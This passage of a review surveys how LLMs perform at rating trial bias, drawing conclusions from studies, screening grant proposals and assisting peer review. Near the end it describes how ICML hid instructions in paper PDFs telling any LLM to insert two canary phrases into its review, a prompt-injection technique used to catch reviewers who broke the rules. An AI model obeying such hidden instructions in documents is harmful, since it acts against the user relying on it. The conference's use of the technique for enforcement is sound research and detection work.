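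*Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with two groups of people on 50 trials. One group had written the published reviews, and the other was a panel that rated the trials without seeing the published ratings. The table gives kappa for each pair.

| RoB 2 domain | o3 and panel | Review authors and panel | o3 and review authors |
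|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 0.03 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Missing outcome data | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Measurement of the outcome | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Choice of reported result | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Overall | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

In three of the five domains, the panel agreed more with o3 than with the review authors. People are not very consistent at this task. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a study in which experienced reviewers reached an overall kappa of only 0.16 on RoB 2. This doesn't establish that LLMs rate bias about as well as people do, because a low kappa can come from a poor rater or from poor reference ratings, and a comparison with published ratings can't show which. Agreement barely better than chance is not evidence of skill in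 either people or LLMs. otto-SR's kappa-like score of 0.98 may be partly due to its reference ratings, which its developers produced by re-examining the original ones.

Some models also judge trials more strictly than human reviewers, while others are more lenient. o3 rated 34% of the 50 trials as high risk, against 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors, and Nyrhi and colleagues' four models were also stricter than the published ratings. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* (Rose, Bidonde and colleagues, 2025) found ChatGPT-4o more lenient. It gave a low-risk rating to 12 of the 53 trials that Cochrane authors had rated as high risk on RoB 1. It saw only the methods sections, so it may have missed problems reported elsewhere in a paper, such as patients dropping out. Either tendency carries over into the GRADE rating, making sound evidence look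 doubtful if the model is too strict, or weak evidence look firm if it is too lenient.

### Why high agreement can mislead

Agreement can mislead for the same reason as accuracy in screening. If people rate 90 of 100 trials as low risk and 10 as high, a model that rates them all as low agrees 90% of the time and finds none of the biased ones. Kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

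κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The model that rates everything as low has a kappa of 0, because chance alone would also produce 90% agreement. In Rose and colleagues' test, ChatGPT-4o agreed with the Cochrane authors on bias from randomisation in 78.7% of trials. Chance alone would have produced 53.9% agreement, so kappa was 0.54.

In Gandhi and colleagues' data, for example, the review authors and the panel gave the same rating to 41 of the 50 trials on randomisation and to 41 on missing outcome data, yet kappa was 0.63 for randomisation and 0.31 for missing data. On randomisation, both groups had marked down seven of the 41 trials they agreed on. On missing data, both had rated all 41 as low risk. They never gave the same rating to a trial that either group thought had a problem with missing data, although the assessment is meant to find such trials.

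Merging categories can hide the same weakness. *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* tested three models with RoB 2 ratings reduced to two categories. Accuracy was about 93% to 98% for randomisation and for selection of the reported result, but much lower when the models had to match the exact rating. A reader needs to know how many of the trials were at low risk before taking 98% as a sign of skill.

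Kappa can be very low when nearly all trials fall in one category, even if two raters rarely disagree. Gandhi and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC2, which is less sensitive to this. Across all three raters, AC2 was between 0.64 and 0.79 for the individual domains, but only 0.30 for the overall rating. It is safest to report the full table of who gave which rating to how many trials, so that readers can count the biased trials that the model missed.

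### Certainty and conclusions

Certainty rating is the least tested of the four acts. The closest evidence comes from *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), which tested how well 22 open-weight LLMs (models anyone can download and run) could grade the strength of evidence for clinical claims. Their stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical estimator that read the models' internal activations did better, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models therefore contained some information about the strength of evidence that their stated grades did not reflect. They were small by current standards, with at most 70 billion parameters, and they graded single claims rather than using the trials to work through the five GRADE reasons.

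*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) presents MedEvidence, the main test of the conclusions LLMs draw from studies. The test has 284 questions based on the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews, such as whether a procedure leads to more strokes than drug treatment, fewer or the same number. Each of 24 LLMs received the studies behind the finding and chose between "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best, DeepSeek V3, matched the review 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 60.4% of the time. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they tended not to choose. Extra medical training didn't help and usually made a model worse.

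DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions when every study pointed to the review's answer, and on 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that LLMs lack scepticism towards weak studies. This comparison is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because DeepSeek V3 itself judged what each study pointed to. If it misread individual studies, it was likely to misread them together as well. Two other findings support the conclusion better. Accuracy was also lower when the reviewers rated the evidence as less certain, and telling the models to grade the evidence did not change the pattern.

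The 62.4% is hard to compare with human performance, because no second group of experts answered the same questions. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, while the Cochrane authors could use full papers. Some of the "errors" concern wording on which careful people differ. For example, a reviewer could label the breast cancer trial's result "no difference" or "uncertain effect", depending on habit. Still, if a model answers "lower" where the reviewers concluded "uncertain", a doctor could read that a treatment works when the reviewers thought nobody knew. All 24 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models.

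### When every quoted fact is right

An appraisal can also be wrong even when every number is correct. One cause is spin, which means reporting a trial so that the treatment looks better than the results justify. According to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026), manual audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field.

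The breast cancer abstract is one of 30 with spin that Yun and colleagues used. Each has a rewritten version with the same trial results but a neutral framing. The neutral version of the breast cancer abstract concludes that A was "not more effective" than B. Yun and colleagues had 22 LLMs rate from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. In an earlier experiment with the same abstracts, clinicians and cancer researchers had rated the treatments 0.71 points higher when the abstract contained spin. The gap was larger for every LLM. Spin also affected the summaries that the LLMs wrote for patients in plain language. When three LLMs scored those summaries, the gaps were 2.5 to 4.3 points.

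Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell spun abstracts from neutral ones 97% of the time when asked, yet spin still shifted its ratings more than it shifted the experts'. Recognising spin and discounting it seem to be separate skills, at least in these models. Yun and colleagues found that prompts could reduce the effect, and two of the prompts they tested told the model whether the abstract contained spin. A team can easily do the same. It can also give the model the outcome data without the authors' conclusions, although the choice of which outcomes to report may itself be part of the spin. The experiment covered only cancer trials and models released by early 2025, so we don't know how much spin affects the models of late 2026.

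A summary can also stretch a finding beyond the people in the study. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts. They counted a conclusion as broad if it dropped the numbers or groups it applied to, moved from past to present tense, or turned a result into a recommendation. For example, "Treatment A delayed progression in these women" might become "treatment A delays progression in breast cancer". Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. Asking ChatGPT-4o for accuracy made the problem worse. It produced 65 summaries with broad conclusions when simply asked to summarize, and 80 when the prompt told it to avoid inaccuracies.

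The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in LLM summaries of full articles as in those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. That comparison covered only OpenAI and DeepSeek models. On abstracts, summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original texts, so not all LLMs broaden conclusions in this way. The definition of a broad conclusion is also strict enough to include a change of tense, which may be harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim. The lost detail still matters in a systematic review, because indirectness in GRADE depends on exactly which patients took part.

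Retracted studies are a simpler problem. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models without internet access the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% to 88% of cases, the models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. They wrongly flagged only 28 of 34,070 sound articles as retracted. The missed retractions mostly reflect missing information rather than poor judgement, because a model can't learn from an abstract that a journal later withdrew the paper. Looking up every included study in a register of retractions would prevent most of these errors. No register lists studies that are merely weak, so the team still needs the risk-of-bias rating for those.

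### Regulators and assessment bodies

Medicines regulators appraise the same kind of evidence, but more is at stake in each decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced in May 2025 that it had completed its first pilot of AI-assisted scientific review, and in June it gave all its staff an LLM-based assistant called Elsa. In July 2025, CNN reported that current and former FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, replied that he had not heard those concerns and that staff did not have to use the tool.

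Invented studies are alarming, but they are easier to catch than most of the errors above because a reviewer who looks up the reference will find that it doesn't exist. Confirming that a reference exists won't reveal that a summary repeats a real trial's spin or draws too broad a conclusion from a correct hazard ratio.

Health technology assessment bodies decide whether a health system should pay for a treatment, and much of their evidence comes from the company that sells it. In August 2024, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) published a position statement on the use of AI to prepare such evidence. NICE expects companies to declare and justify their use of AI, and to use it to support human judgement rather than replace it. NICE can use these declarations to decide which parts of a submission to check, but someone still has to read the trial to find out whether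 an AI-written summary plays down a failed result.

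## Sorting grant proposals

A grant proposal describes research not yet done, so an AI evaluator has only a plan to judge. Funders are interested in AI evaluators because they receive more proposals than their reviewers can read. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that applications to 12 funders were on average 57% higher in 2025 than in 2022. At UKRI, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved, so an applicant's chances fell by nearly three quarters. Reviewers are also hard to find. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) cites a private estimate that nine out of ten people decline when UKRI asks them for a review.

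### Eligibility, priorities and predicted success

Funders use the word "triage" for tasks that carry very different risks. The simplest is checking eligibility. The CRANE (2026) call for cybersecurity research let each member of the network lead only one proposal and limited the main text to between 1,500 and 4,000 words, depending on the sum requested. Software can use records to check whether a proposal meets such rules, and an applicant can prove that the software made a mistake.

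Matching a proposal to a call's priorities takes more interpretation. CRANE wanted projects centred on cybersecurity, and people could disagree about whether a study of how nurses share passwords qualifies. But the criterion is written down, so an applicant can at least dispute how the funder applied it. *SAGE* (2026) presents a system for judging proposals against written criteria. The system divides 8 criteria into 228 small checks, has an LLM work through them using evidence from the application, and gives the result to an expert to verify.

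Predicting success means estimating how reviewers would rate a proposal. A funder can train a model on old proposals and their scores, without giving it any criteria. The model then reproduces past panels' preferences, including any they never wrote down. An applicant rejected by the model can't show that it misapplied a rule, because it wasn't given any rules to apply.

### A keyword list and an LLM on 959 proposals

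*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of checking whether proposals fit a funding call. The test used 959 proposals to a national programme in India, whose screening committee had sent 323 to peer review and rejected 636. One method searched each proposal's stated objectives for keywords people had chosen to match the programme's priorities. The other asked an unnamed LLM whether the objectives fitted the programme's themes.

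| | Keyword method | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's choices kept | 255 | 148 |
| Committee's choices wrongly excluded | 68 | 175 |
| Other proposals wrongly kept | 115 | 96 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 46% |
| Accuracy | 81% | 72% |

The LLM excluded more than half of the proposals the committee wanted reviewed. Its accuracy of 72% is also poor, since rejecting all 959 proposals would have been 66% accurate.

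Nagarajappa and colleagues don't quantify the harm of either kind of error, but their counts can be compared. The LLM spared reviewers 19 unsuitable proposals but lost 107 more of the suitable ones. It would therefore be the better choice only for a funder who thought that losing a suitable proposal did less than a fifth of the harm of reviewing an unsuitable one. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that losing a suitable proposal does more harm, because later reviewers can't correct the error.

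The comparison may be unfair to the LLM. The researchers added fixed rules that excluded any proposal containing certain out-of-scope phrases, which may account for some of the 175. They also don't describe a separate test set, so the keywords may have been fitted to the proposals they were tested on. A more lenient prompt might well have kept more proposals, as it does in screening for systematic reviews. The study is therefore weak evidence that keywords beat LLMs in general, and even the keyword method missed a fifth of the committee's choices. But it is a good reason for a funder to try a cheap, transparent method before paying for a complicated one.

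### The "la Caixa" Foundation's system

The best-documented attempt to predict success comes from the "la Caixa" Foundation, a large charity in Barcelona. Its main health programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year from Spain and Portugal. About 200 outside reviewers score them from 1 to 8, around 80 applicants get an interview, and roughly one application in twenty wins a grant.

*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation filters applications before review. The foundation trained three small language models on the full texts of earlier proposals and their review scores, leaving out personal information about the applicants. Each model sorts a new proposal into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class was for proposals with a predicted score below 5.54. The system flags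 a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two of the three are versions of the same model, so agreement among all three is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent models.

Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about removing it, the proposal goes to full review. The system therefore loses a good proposal only if both readers make the same mistake. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reported that applicants could not appeal a removal, and considered this a serious gap.

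The foundation tried the system in 2022 without acting on its output, and began using it in 2023. The last row of the table comes from Nature's *When AI rejects your grant proposal* and probably describes the 2025 round.

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Reinstated by readers | Removed | Removed proposals that deserved funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only | 1 |
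| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 | unknown |
| Probably 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 | unknown |

The readers told the foundation that knowing an algorithm had rejected a proposal might bias them against it. But they still reinstated 26% of the flagged proposals in 2022, 36% in 2023 and 38% in the latest of these rounds.

### The missing outcomes

In the round that Nature reported, 638 proposals went to full review and 34 won funding, a success rate of 5.3%. About four of the 76 removed proposals would have won if they had been of average quality, and almost none if the system works as intended. The foundation can't tell from that round which is true, because nobody reviewed the 76 proposals in full or funded the projects.

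This is the missing-outcome problem. It also occurs in evidence reviews, when software screens out relevant studies and nobody sees them. A funder could use a bad filter for years and notice only that its reviewers had less to read and that it still had plenty of good projects to fund.

Retraining can make the problem worse. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe a plan to retrain the models every year and to use previously removed proposals as examples of weak ones, although no reviewer has scored them. If the system wrongly removes a strong proposal, the next version may learn that similar proposals are weak. The foundation relies on its human readers to keep such mistakes out of the training data, but the same readers approved the removals.

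Older ways of reducing the number of applications also leave some outcomes unknown. Some UKRI calls limit how many applications each university may submit, so the universities choose which projects to drop, and UKRI never sees those proposals. Salmon quotes a UKRI-commissioned review that found anecdotal evidence that universities are less experienced at parts of this selection.

The 2022 trial is valuable because every proposal went through the normal process regardless of what the models predicted. Of the 86 proposals the system would have removed, one won a grant. At a 5% success rate, 86 average proposals would have produced about four winners, with roughly a one in fifteen chance of producing one or none. This is fairly good evidence that these 86 proposals were weaker than average, though it comes from a single round.

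In 2022 and 2023, the readers reinstated 65 flagged proposals and sent them on to review. If these proposals had been average, about ten would have reached the interview stage. Only one did, and it didn't win funding. The readers had thought these were the flagged proposals most worth a second look, so the models seem to be good at finding proposals that this programme's reviewers will score poorly.

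### Testing with a random sample

A funder can get this kind of evidence without suspending its filter for a whole round. It can send a random sample of the rejected proposals to full review, without telling the reviewers which proposals were rejected, and fund any that succeed. The sample has to be random because readers reinstate the proposals they find promising, and these may differ from the other rejected proposals.

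Reviewing a sample of 20 of the 76 proposals would have added about 3% to the work of the "la Caixa" Foundation's reviewers and used up about a quarter of the saving. But so few proposals win funding that the number of winners in the sample would be a poor measure of its quality. Even if the 20 were of average quality, only about one would be expected to win, and there would be a one in three chance that none did.

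The review scores are more useful because every sampled proposal gets one. The models predict that all 20 will score in the bottom class. If 5 of them score higher, the best estimate is that the models were wrong about a quarter of the removed proposals, or 19 of the 76. With a sample of 20, the true share could be anywhere from about a tenth to a half, so the foundation would need to repeat the test over several rounds. The foundation could also train the next version of the models on these scores instead of assuming that the removed proposals would have failed.

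Such a test measures only whether the system agrees with the funder's reviewers. It can't establish what an unfunded project would have discovered, and nor can any other test. The reviewers are also an uncertain standard. In the foundation's 2020 round, proposals moved by an average of nearly four places out of twelve between the outside reviewers' ranking and the interview panel's.

### A proposal unlike any past winner

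AI triage may remove unconventional proposals as well as the weak or immature ones that funders usually say triage is meant to remove. The "la Caixa" models classify a proposal by its statistical similarity to earlier ones. They have no class for proposals unlike their training data, so they put an unfamiliar one in the bottom, middle or top class. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that the models may flag an unusually innovative proposal that isn't poor, and they rely on the human readers to keep it from being rejected.

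In the 2022 trial, both readers agreed to remove the flagged project that later won funding. It was very different from the programme's usual winners, and its outside reviewers were divided because some thought its impact would be too local. The readers also agreed to remove another unusual project that later won funding, one of 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had mixed in with the flagged ones. Knowing what kind of project usually wins probably makes the readers quick to recognise a hopeless application, but also inclined to distrust an unfamiliar one.

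The programme's panel chose to fund both projects, so such triage can remove proposals that aren't weak, at least by the programme's own standard. Two cases can't establish how often this happens. Interview panels can also be conservative, but the normal process let these applicants explain their ideas in person.

Some of the readers suggested a lottery among the proposals that pass an initial screening. The foundation rejected the idea because about 30% of the proposals that reach reviewers are still immature. Removing 86 proposals at random in 2022 would probably have eliminated about four winners, while the system would have eliminated one. But a lottery would have been no more likely to eliminate unusual projects than conventional ones. A funder that mainly wants solid projects therefore has good reason to prefer the models, but a funder running a call like CRANE's, where applicants were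 told that "speculative and adventurous proposals are welcome", has much less.

Applicants may also be writing more conventional proposals. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026) describes a study of proposals to the US National Institutes of Health. Those with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing tended to resemble ideas that had already been funded, and were four percentage points more likely to win funding. A filter trained on past winners would probably reward that resemblance further. An unusual proposal could then be rejected by one funder after another if they all used the same model.

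One remedy is to fund some projects before they can compete for grants. Trattner and LaRosa argue that funders and universities need a way to support worthwhile questions on which researchers can't yet write a competitive application, such as those for which nobody has collected data.

### What UKRI's tests have found

UKRI has funded a different approach, in which a general LLM scores proposals against the funder's criteria without training on past decisions. KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes the project's plans to test AI for triaging proposals, acting as a third reviewer, summarising reviews and scoring single criteria such as originality. Thelwall, Yusuf and colleagues' test on 2,267 applications, published in September 2026, seems to come from this project.

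The best of the six models was Google's Gemma 3 27B, with ten scores averaged for each proposal. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores and 0.17 with those of panel members. Given two proposals, it would pick the one the reviewers preferred 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its scores were also higher than the reviewers' and closer together, so a funder could use them to rank proposals but not with a pass mark designed for human reviewers.

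These figures probably underestimate what AI can do. UKRI allowed only models that could run inside its secure system, so the researchers couldn't test the strongest commercial ones, and the models were given only two sections of each application. But more text doesn't always help. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall tested the same model on 142 Swedish medical applications from 1994. Its scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores when it read only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it read the full proposals. The difference may be due to chance in such a small sample, but there is no sign that the model benefited from the details.

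Thelwall and colleagues propose using such scores for quick desk rejections. The risk of losing strong proposals this way depends heavily on how many the funder rejects. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve with the correlation of 0.26, rejecting the lowest-ranked tenth would lose about 3% of the proposals that reviewers would place in their top tenth, compared with 10% for a random cut. Rejecting the lower half would lose about 31% of them, compared with 50% for a random cut. A ranking this weak may therefore be tolerable for removing a small group at the bottom, but it is a very poor way to reject half the proposals.

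CRANE's tool rejected half of the proposals. How well it ranked them is unknown, but the network has promised to reassess every application, which creates an unplanned test of the tool. CRANE does not seem to have published how many of the AI-rejected proposals human reviewers rated highly. If it does, funders will have outcome data they normally lack. The reassessment will be most informative if the new reviewers don't know which proposals the tool rejected.

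UKRI's own next step is more cautious. From October 2026, UKRI is testing triage by its staff, including desk rejection, and exploring AI assessment separately. The AI work begins with a retrospective trial that compares AI assessments of past applications with the decisions people made. As in the 2022 trial in Barcelona, the outcome is known for every application that received a full review, and no applicant can lose a grant because of the trial. But some of the funded projects have since produced publications, so UKRI will have to make sure that the models can't use these to identify which applications were funded.

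Funders can also use AI to reconsider proposals they are about to reject. Stanford's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a test in which a funding team ran its selection as usual, then showed AI reports to the decision makers before they settled the final shortlist. The reports included points that human reviewers had missed and informed decisions on borderline proposals. The account comes from the team that ran the test, and an AI report can still lead people to reject a good project. But people had already assessed the proposals without AI, so the team could see what the reports added.

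### What funders allow

Most published rules restrict what individual reviewers may do. The European Research Council's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), one of the strictest, forbids reviewers to use AI to assess a proposal's merit or to summarise it as a substitute for reading it in full, even if the AI runs on their own computers and nothing would leak. They may use AI to search for background information and to polish their language. Since April 2026, the Australian Research Council has allowed assessors to use AI only for the grammar, spelling, formatting and readability of assessments they have drafted. *Updated Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Canadian funders CIHR, NSERC, SSHRC and CFI, bars their reviewers from using online AI tools in evaluations. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues reported in 2024 that the US National Institutes of Health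 had prohibited the use of generative AI to analyse proposals and write reviews.

In June 2026, UKRI, Wellcome and five other British funders revised the Research Funders Policy Group's *Funders joint statement*. Under the revised statement, reviewers may not put confidential applications into generative AI tools to develop their reviews. The funders may process applications with secure AI tools, but they state that they do not use generative AI to make funding decisions. The statement doesn't specify whether removing a proposal before review counts as a funding decision, although removal has the same effect on the applicant as a rejection.

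CRANE published its call in the same month. It told applicants that it might use AI in the "initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that the award panel would make the final ranking decisions. An applicant could reasonably have concluded that a person would read every proposal.

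## Peer review: assistance and delegated judgement

Funders decide whether to let AI sort proposals, but in peer review the choice often lies with individual reviewers, who can paste an unpublished paper into a chatbot and submit the result as their own. Most of the evidence comes from computer science, where conferences review and publish full papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026.

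### Help with reading and help with judging

Conferences differ widely in how they let reviewers use LLMs. According to Kim and colleagues' overview, the computer vision conference CVPR bans their use, conferences run by the computing society ACM allow them only for help with language, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) mainly requires reviewers to disclose what they used. All of them expect reviewers to form their own judgement. Many therefore try to distinguish using an LLM to understand a paper or word a review from delegating the critique to it.

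ICML's permissive policy for 2026 distinguishes assistance from delegated judgement in unusual detail. Reviewers may ask an LLM to explain parts of the paper, find related work and polish a review they have written. They may not ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, for key points or an outline, or for questions for the authors.

Some common uses fall close to the line between assistance and delegated judgement. ICML allows reviewers to ask an LLM clarifying questions about a paper but not to ask for a summary, although the answers to enough clarifying questions amount to one. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organisers excluded summaries to keep human assessment central. Other researchers see summaries as harmless. In *Beyond Detection*, Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) analysed 448 social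 media posts about AI in peer review and found that summarising was among the commonly accepted uses.

ICML also lets reviewers ask how a paper overlaps with earlier work. If the LLM replies that another group published the main result two years ago, it has supplied most of the argument for rejecting the paper as unoriginal. What sounds like a clarifying question, such as "Why does step 4 follow?", can turn up the same error as a request for weaknesses, such as "Is this proof wrong?" Turning notes into full text can also involve more than wording. If the note says only "weak baselines", the LLM has to decide which comparisons are missing and why they matter.

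Kim and colleagues surveyed ICML reviewers anonymously after the conference. The table shows what the 425 respondents under the permissive policy reported doing.

| Use of an LLM | Status under the policy | Reviewers reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking technical correctness | Not addressed | 40.7% |
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | Forbidden | 24.2% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not addressed | 22.8% |
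| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Understanding, evaluating or answering the authors' reply | Not addressed | 15.3% |
| Identifying strengths and weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |

In total, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful uses often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what the policy allowed. One said the LLM may have influenced them to change their final judgement.

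A simpler test is whether the reviewer or the LLM thought of a criticism first. ICML's suggested workflow follows this idea by having reviewers write down the strengths, the weaknesses and their overall judgement without the LLM, then use it to polish the text. This is good advice for a conscientious reviewer, but the conference can't check whether reviewers followed it, because a finished review doesn't show the order in which it was written.

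### The ICML 2026 experiment

ICML 2026 also had a conservative policy, which banned reviewers from using LLMs, except those built into tools such as search engines and spelling checkers. The organisers offered both policies because, in their surveys of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission. Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper, and did so for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track. Half of the reviewers were willing to work under either policy.

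Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped to run the conference, randomised within these preferences in two ways. First, of the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed LLMs, they switched a random 10% to the conservative policy. Every reviewer of a switched paper worked under the ban, while the other papers could have reviewers under either policy.

| | Switched to conservative (1,686 papers) | Left under permissive (15,191 papers) |
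|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions, but reviews were about 7% longer under the permissive policy. Given the number of papers, acceptance rates are unlikely to differ by more than about three percentage points.

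In the second randomisation, Kim and colleagues placed 1,008 reviewers under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. All of these reviewers would accept either policy and had been assigned only papers that allowed LLMs. For 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, they could compare reviews of the same paper. Scores differed by an average of 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071), and reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% longer.

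Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewers, also rated the quality of many reviews. In the first comparison, they rated reviews slightly higher under the permissive policy, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of that gap, and the second comparison found no difference in quality. But 76% of reviewers who used LLMs said in the survey that LLMs had improved their reviews.

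### Being allowed to use an LLM and using one

The experiment measured the effect of assigning reviewers to a policy, which can be much smaller than the effect of using an LLM. In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using an LLM, and 8.5% of those under the permissive policy said they hadn't used one, so both groups in each comparison contained users and non-users.

The gap between the two effects depends on how many reviewers changed their behaviour because of the policy. If LLM use has the same average effect on everyone's scores, and the policy affects scores only through LLM use, then

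effect of assignment = effect of use × extra share of reviewers who use an LLM

According to the survey, 91.5% of reviewers used an LLM under the permissive policy and 22.5% under the ban, a difference of 69 percentage points. If that is accurate, the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.071 points, corresponds to an effect of LLM use on scores of about 0.10 points. But Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of the randomised reviewers' reviews through Pangram, a commercial program that classifies text as human-written, AI-generated or mixed. It classed 64.6% of reviews under the permissive policy as AI-generated or mixed, compared with 51.8% under the ban, a difference of only 13 percentage points. If that was the real difference in use, the effect on scores could be as large as 0.55 points. An effect of that size would matter a great deal to authors, because papers' average scores had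 a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

Neither estimate of the extra share is reliable. Some people who broke the rules may not have admitted it, and Pangram can't detect a reviewer who used an LLM only to understand the paper. The average could also hide opposite effects, if LLMs made some reviewers harsher and others kinder. Because both policies forbade reviewers to delegate the critique, the experiment can't show what would happen if LLMs wrote the reviews.

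The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has designed an experiment that should reveal more about how reviewers actually use LLMs. For each paper, NeurIPS randomly assigns volunteer reviewers to work without assistance, with an LLM and little guidance, or with an LLM and structured guidance. The NeurIPS interface logs every exchange with the LLM, and the area chairs who rate the reviews don't know which of the three conditions produced each review. NeurIPS does not seem to have published any results yet.

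### How many reviews AI writes

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) uses Pangram's classification of all 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, which labels 15,899 (21%) as AI-generated. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose LLM use, but the labels don't show how many did, so the number of undisclosed AI-written reviews is unknown.

At ICML 2026, three ways of measuring LLM use gave very different answers.

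| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught by the organisers' hidden markers | about 1.5% | about 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated or mixed | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The survey figure for the ban is probably too low, because the organisers didn't invite reviewers they had already caught, and reviewers with the top award for quality were overrepresented among respondents. Pangram's figure may be too high as a measure of rule-breaking, because the ban exempted grammar checkers, some of which now rewrite whole sentences. Still, the whole gap between 1.5% and 51.8% is hard to explain without much rule-breaking that the markers missed.

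Detectors like Pangram are a poor basis for punishing anyone. NeurIPS reports that audits of Pangram found a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a conference checking the roughly 53,000 ICML reviews written under the ban could wrongly accuse about 50 reviewers. The rate may be much higher for human-written reviews polished by an LLM. Kim and colleagues cite a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often labelled such reviews as LLM-written.

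Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show whether a reviewer had delegated the critique. A reviewer who spends a day on a paper and then has an LLM tidy the English, as ICML's permissive policy allows, may produce text that looks AI-generated. Reviewers may also produce human-looking text by rewording an LLM's criticisms. Agarwal and colleagues knew when they wrote the policy that allowing polishing would rule out some detection tools. They allowed it because about 40% of surveyed reviewers said that without help with their writing they would be hampered and might stop reviewing.

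### ICML's hidden markers

ICML enforced its ban using a method that doesn't depend on writing style, which Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). For each paper, the organisers drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any LLM that read it to include both phrases in the review. A reviewer reading the PDF would normally not see the instruction, but one who uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases. A person then checked every match, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

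The organisers found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs. They deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews contained the phrases. Of the 506, 398 were reviewing as a condition of submitting a paper. ICML rejected the 497 papers linked to them, about 2% of all submissions, without further review. The rejections also affected co-authors who had nothing to do with the reviews.

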